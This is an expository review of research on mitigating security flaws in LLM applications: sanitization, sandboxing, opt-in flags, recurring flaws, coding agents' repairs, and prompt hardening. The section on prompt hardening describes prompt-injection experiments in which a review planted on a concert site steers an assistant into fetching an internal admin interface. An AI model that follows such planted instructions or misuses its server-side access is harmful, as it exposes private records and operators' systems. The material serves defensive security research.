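Sanitization is popular because a developer can often add a few conditions without changing the rest of the program. How much it reduces the program's trust in model output depends on the rules, since a block list still lets through anything its developers didn't anticipate. LangChain's patches to PALChain show how a block list grows. The first filter banned four function names, the second banned a fifth, and the third added a list of eight internal Python attributes.

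Secure replacement covers many kinds of change. The most useful one for model output is probably replacing a general-purpose sink with a narrower one, as LangChain did with its calculator. Shen and colleagues recommend something similar for agents' tools. Instead of one tool that runs any code, a data analysis agent could have separate tools for fetching, processing and charting data, each with only the permissions it needs. The processing tool might still have to run fairly general code, but it could do so without network access.

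Developers used isolation to fix only two flaws, although many agent projects offer a container as an option. A container suits code that reads some data and returns an answer, but it is much less suitable if the agent has to make lasting changes, for example to a database or a user's phone. Its protection also depends on what it can reach. If it can connect to the internet, harmful code inside it may still be able to send out whatever data the user supplied.

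A security notice does not change the code. Moving code to an experimental package changes little more, although it removes the risk for developers who never install the package.

### Flags that make the user accept the risk

The study does not count opt-in flags such as LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` as a separate strategy. While such a flag is off, the program does not trust the output at all. Once someone turns it on, the program may trust the output as completely as before the fix, and that person becomes responsible. PALChain's first filter had two such flags, one for imports and one for running commands, both off by default.

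Shen and colleagues found 12 flaws that attackers might still be able to exploit if users configured the program badly. They count these as properly mitigated but doubt that users know enough to choose safe settings, particularly when unsafe ones are more convenient. They suggest tools that recommend a configuration for each use and warn about dangerous choices. Such a tool would not have helped the administrators who installed Langflow's data analysis component, because Langflow's developers had turned the flag on in the code.

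A flag is more useful than a notice because developers can't miss it entirely. The feature doesn't work until their code includes the word "dangerous", though they could copy that line from a tutorial.

### How often the flaw stayed exploitable

Of the 159 mitigated flaws, 104 (65%) were no longer exploitable and 12 (8%) were exploitable only in some configurations. Attackers could still exploit the other 43 (27%). In 17 of these, developers had relied entirely on a notice or a move to an experimental package. In another 24, they had added incomplete sanitization that attackers could bypass.

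Shen and colleagues' totals allow rough estimates of each strategy's failure rate, which the paper does not report. Developers used sanitization in 93 cases, and incomplete rules left the flaw exploitable in 24 of them, or about a quarter. Between 25 and 37 flaws received a notice, a move or both, depending on how often the two went together, so the 17 failures are between 46% and 68% of that group. This high share is not surprising, because neither strategy stops an attack. The developers may have considered the matter settled once they had told users.

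Fixes failed much more often when the flaw involved model output used as a tool's arguments. Such flaws make up 24 of the 43 that stayed exploitable. The study does not include the number that developers tried to mitigate, but it can be at most 46, because there are 52 such flaws in total and they account for most of the ten that developers acknowledged and left alone. At least 52% of the mitigations for these flaws therefore failed, compared with at most 17% for all other flaws.

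Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the open-ended design of agents, but the choice of fix strategy may also explain part of it. Moving a feature to an experimental package, as LangChain and LlamaIndex did, does not remove the flaw. A developer who finds a flaw hard to fix is more likely to settle for a warning, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

### Flaws that came back

If a fix is incomplete, the flaw may return under a new identifier. In *SoK*, an earlier version of their study of 529 flaws, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the 300 that had an available fix, reading the code changes and the discussions between reporters and maintainers. They judged 24 of the fixes (8%) ineffective, and these led to 34 further flaws.

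Path traversal accounts for 11 of the ineffective fixes and 16 of the later flaws. For example, MLflow, a program for tracking machine learning experiments, checked file paths before deleting anything, but an attacker could disguise a forbidden path by encoding some of its characters. The patch decoded paths too many times and mishandled some special characters, so a differently encoded path could still get through. This flaw didn't involve a model, and developers were writing incomplete filters long before they had to handle model output.

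Injection accounts for six ineffective fixes and nine later flaws. The researchers' example of such a fix is LlamaIndex's ban on underscores in generated code. They labelled one of the six fixes with MITRE's category for unvalidated model output, and that fix led to four later flaws. This is the highest ratio of recurrences to failed fixes of any category in the study, but it means little because it is based on one fix. Other failures that involved a model may be listed under code injection.

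The 8% is much lower than the 27% in the agent study. One reason is that Shen and colleagues count a warning as a mitigation. Without the 17 flaws that had only a notice or a move, their figure is 26 out of 142, or 18%. Wang and colleagues also studied a wider range of software, in which fewer flaws involve an agent's tools. Every ineffective fix they counted led to at least one later reported flaw. A weak fix that nobody has tried to bypass would still look effective, so 8% is best read as a minimum.

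Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found no patch for 4 of their 50 advisories, all rated high or critical. They explain that a repair would often have meant restructuring a central part of the program. In one case, the maintainer considered a patch unnecessary because the flaw affected only an unusual or outdated way of running the software. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have quietly fixed some of the four.

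They also saw no sign that the projects ran automatic security checks whenever someone changed the code. Such checks could run the original attack and its known variations, and would warn developers if a later change made the program vulnerable again, but they could not test for a bypass that nobody had thought of.

### Where the check goes

Two flaws show why it matters where a check is placed. Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to repair flaws that developers had already fixed, then compared some failed attempts with the developers' patches.

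The first flaw, CVE-2024-12911, was in a LlamaIndex feature that ran model-written queries in SQLite, a small database system. SQLite lets a query attach another database file and can create the file if it doesn't exist. An attacker who influenced the model could use this to create files on the machine or make the service unavailable.

The coding agent wrote a filter that searched each query for dangerous words, including "attach". This blocked the attack, but a query's wording is a poor guide to what it will do, so the filter also blocked harmless queries in which the word was only a name. If a shop's table of customer emails had a column called `attach`, staff could no longer ask about it.

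LlamaIndex's developers used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the database calls to check each action a statement would perform. Their authorizer blocks attaching files but allows ordinary reading, regardless of column names or how the model phrases the query. The developers still had to decide which actions to block.

The OSV database lists the fix in version 0.5.1, but GitLab's lists it in 0.12.3. LlamaIndex is distributed as several packages with separate version numbers, which might explain the difference.

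The second flaw, CVE-2024-3402, was in ChuanhuChatGPT, which displayed replies through Gradio, a library for building web interfaces. Gradio can sanitize the messages it displays, but ChuanhuChatGPT had turned this off, so a script in a model's reply could run in the user's browser.

The coding agent added escaping to the code that normally prepares messages for display, which stopped three variants of the attack. But messages already in their final format skipped that code, and the agent left this shortcut unchanged, so scripts in those messages still ran. The developers turned sanitization back on in Gradio itself, which every message passes through before anyone sees it, so their fix also covered messages that took the shortcut.

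AnythingLLM's developers had made much the same mistake as the coding agent by sanitizing saved messages but not messages as they arrived. A check at the sink, the point where the output is used, avoids this mistake because the developer doesn't have to find every route the output can take to get there.

The record for ChuanhuChatGPT is also unusual because it compares how the program treated users and the model. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-3402 Detail*, the developers had tried to validate user input, but the program did not properly sanitize or validate the model's output. This comes closer than most records to showing special trust in a model. However, the developers may have turned sanitization off for another reason, such as to display formatting that it would have removed.

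### An experiment in automatic repair

These two repairs come from a larger experiment in which Ma and colleagues tested whether flaws that depend on a model's action are harder to repair than other flaws in LLM software. They used the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 75 others from their dataset. They paired five repair tools (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). AutoCodeRover and Agentless work only on Python, so these two attempted 35 of the 41 flaws and 50 of the 75.

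For each flaw, the tool received the code and a description of the problem with any hints about the solution removed. A repair counted as a success only if it passed every security and functionality test for that flaw. The security tests included the published attack and variants of it that worked on the old version and failed on the fixed one. The functionality tests covered normal use and passed on both versions. Across all the flaws, there were 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests.

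On average, the 20 pairings repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points less than their average for the other flaws. All 20 did worse on the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, though some only slightly. The best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% of them and 56% of the others.

Results varied widely depending on how the program used the output. The table adds up the attempts from all 20 pairings, so its overall percentages differ slightly from the averages above.

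| What the program did with the output | Flaws | Attempts | Successful repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran it as code | 20 | 400 | 135 | 34% |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 | 132 | 16 | 12% |
| Let it choose or control an action | 7 | 116 | 12 | 10% |
| Displayed it | 4 | 64 | 5 | 8% |
| Parsed it or passed it on | 3 | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| All LLM-in-the-loop flaws | 41 | 772 | 201 | 26% |
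| Other flaws in LLM software | 75 | 1,300 | 491 | 38% |

A few of the published totals for individual pairings do not match the results by category, but the differences cancel out in these sums.

Ma and colleagues suggest that code flaws are easier to repair because a call to `exec` or `eval` is easy to find and shows where the fix should go. Parsers also have clearly defined inputs and outputs. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Display flaws were the hardest to repair, and 15 of the 20 pairings repaired none of them.

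Most of the categories are also very small. The 60 attempts on parsing flaws covered only three flaws, so one unusually easy flaw could account for much of the 55%. Only the code category, with 20 flaws, is large enough to support a general statement, and its 34% is close to the 38% for other flaws.

The choice of model affected repair rates more than the type of flaw did. Across all five tools, GPT-4o repaired 10% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws it attempted and 20% of the others, while GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 37% and 45%. Newer models would probably do better on both groups. The models may have reproduced some repairs from memory, because the flaws and their official patches date from 2023 to 2025 and could have been in the training data.

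The researchers also state that LLM-in-the-loop flaws are 15.5 points harder to repair than conventional vulnerabilities. This comparison is much weaker because the conventional figures are seven published scores from other benchmarks. Six of them come from versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can resolve ordinary GitHub issues, not security flaws specifically.

### Whether the model is what makes the repair hard

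The two groups of flaws differ in more than the model's involvement. For example, the LLM-in-the-loop flaws tend to be more severe. Ma and colleagues used a logistic regression to allow for such differences:

ln(odds of repair) = α + βSᵢ + γⱼ + δ·Xᵢ

Here i is the flaw and j is the pairing of tool and model. S is 1 for an LLM-in-the-loop flaw and 0 for any other, γ allows some pairings to be better than others, and X holds the flaw's programming language, severity and year of disclosure. The odds ratio of interest is exp(β), and a value below 1 means that LLM-in-the-loop flaws are harder to repair than others with the same characteristics.

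The odds ratio was 0.578 with no controls and ranged from 0.557 to 0.595 with one control at a time. Other flaws had an average success rate of 36.6%, or about 58 successes for every 100 failures. An odds ratio of 0.578 would lower this to 33 successes per 100 failures, a success rate of 25%.

When the researchers combined all the controls, the odds ratio rose to 0.776. By the same calculation, the success rate would be about 31%, which closes roughly half of the original gap. Because 0.776 is still below 1, they take the result as further confirmation that the flaws are harder to repair. But they give no confidence interval for it, and the intervals for the earlier estimates reached up to 0.987, so an interval around 0.776 might well include 1. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that repair tools do worse on these flaws, but only weak evidence that the model's involvement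 is the cause.

The developers' own patches for LLM-in-the-loop flaws changed a median of 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for other flaws. Both kinds of patch usually affected a single file. The regression did not control for patch size, so the tools may have done worse on LLM-in-the-loop flaws because larger repairs offer more chances to make a mistake.

Ma and colleagues found that all of the changes concerned the boundary between the model and the rest of the program, but they had already removed changes unrelated to security, which limits what this result shows. Still, the difference in the size of the fixes is consistent with the individual records. A developer may need one line to validate a port number, whereas Langroid's developers had to write code to parse each SQL statement and decide which statement types to accept.

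### How the repairs failed

Of the 571 failed attempts to fix LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 102 produced no usable patch. Among the other 469, the largest group was 219 patches that kept the program working but left at least one attack open. Another 120 stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate function. Together, these two groups make up 72% of the failed patches. Only 53 patches failed both kinds of test. The remaining categories, such as changes in the wrong place, overlap with others, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

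The failed patch for ChuanhuChatGPT is in the group of 219, and the one for LlamaIndex is in the group of 120. Ma and colleagues conclude that the tools try to fix these flaws by filtering text near the model, although the danger comes from what the database or browser does with that text. They recommend that developers test both harmful output and normal use, which would have exposed both mistakes.

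The experiment provides little evidence about whether the developers' own fixes held. The researchers kept an attack variant only if the official patch blocked it, so the patch passed every test by design. If the developers had written an incomplete filter, as LangChain's did for PALChain, an equally incomplete filter from a repair tool would also have passed. Removing a feature would have been safer, but a tool that did so would have failed the functionality tests.

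The tests also replayed fixed examples of harmful output instead of calling a live model. This makes the results repeatable and suits the question, since a secure sink should be safe whatever the model returns. It also means that a repair tool could not pass by adding a warning to the prompt.

### Changing the prompt

Adding rules to the prompt, often called prompt hardening, appeals to developers because it requires no code changes. However, the program still relies on the model's output, and now also depends on the model following the new rules.

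Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested this on a website they built for the purpose. Its assistant answers questions about concerts by fetching data from web addresses that the model supplies, and the code does not check those addresses. The same server has an administrative interface that outsiders cannot reach, but the assistant can, because its requests come from inside the server. The assistant is therefore a confused deputy, and the attacker tries to use its access to read private records or delete data.

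Each attack was tried ten times on each of seven models. With an ordinary prompt, five of the models were vulnerable to at least one of four direct attacks, in which the attacker types into the chat. All four worked every time on Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt. The code was identical in each case, so the site's security depended entirely on which model it used. An operator who switched models might remove the site's only protection without realising it.

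The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and events and instructed the model to refuse anything else. It stopped every direct attack on all seven models. The researchers also tried an indirect attack, placing a harmful instruction in a concert review to target visitors who ask about the concert.

| Model | Indirect attacks that worked with the ordinary prompt | With the hardened prompt |
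|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The other five | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say that hardening amplified the attack on Llama, but the evidence for that is thin. They had added text to the planted review to get around the new rules, so the rise from six to ten may be due to the stronger attack and not to the hardened prompt. The ten trials also took place within a single conversation, where a model that has complied once may be more likely to do so again. The result does show that a model given an explicit list of permitted addresses could still fetch one that was not on it.

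Models seem to have become harder to manipulate. Techniques similar to those that had defeated every rule in the earlier prompt-to-SQL study with GPT-3.5 did not work on the newer models. But the researchers did not try to improve the attacks, as a determined attacker would, so the failures do not show that the newer models are safe.

Prompt hardening is useful as extra protection, as better tool descriptions were with GPT-4o. But if it is the only fix, the program still relies on the model to produce safe output.

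Ready-made filters for model output may not fill the gap. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that most of the checks in Guardrails AI, a library of such filters, did not directly apply to the attacks their paper describes. The exception was a check for SQL.

The researchers recommend that the application check whatever the model supplies. On the concert site, the model would name an event, and the program would confirm that the event exists and build the address itself. Because the model would never choose an address, a planted review could at worst make the assistant look up the wrong concert. The network could also block the assistant's requests to the administrative interface, and the interface could require a login even for requests from the same server. The researchers did not test these measures, but none of them depends on how the model responds to an attack.
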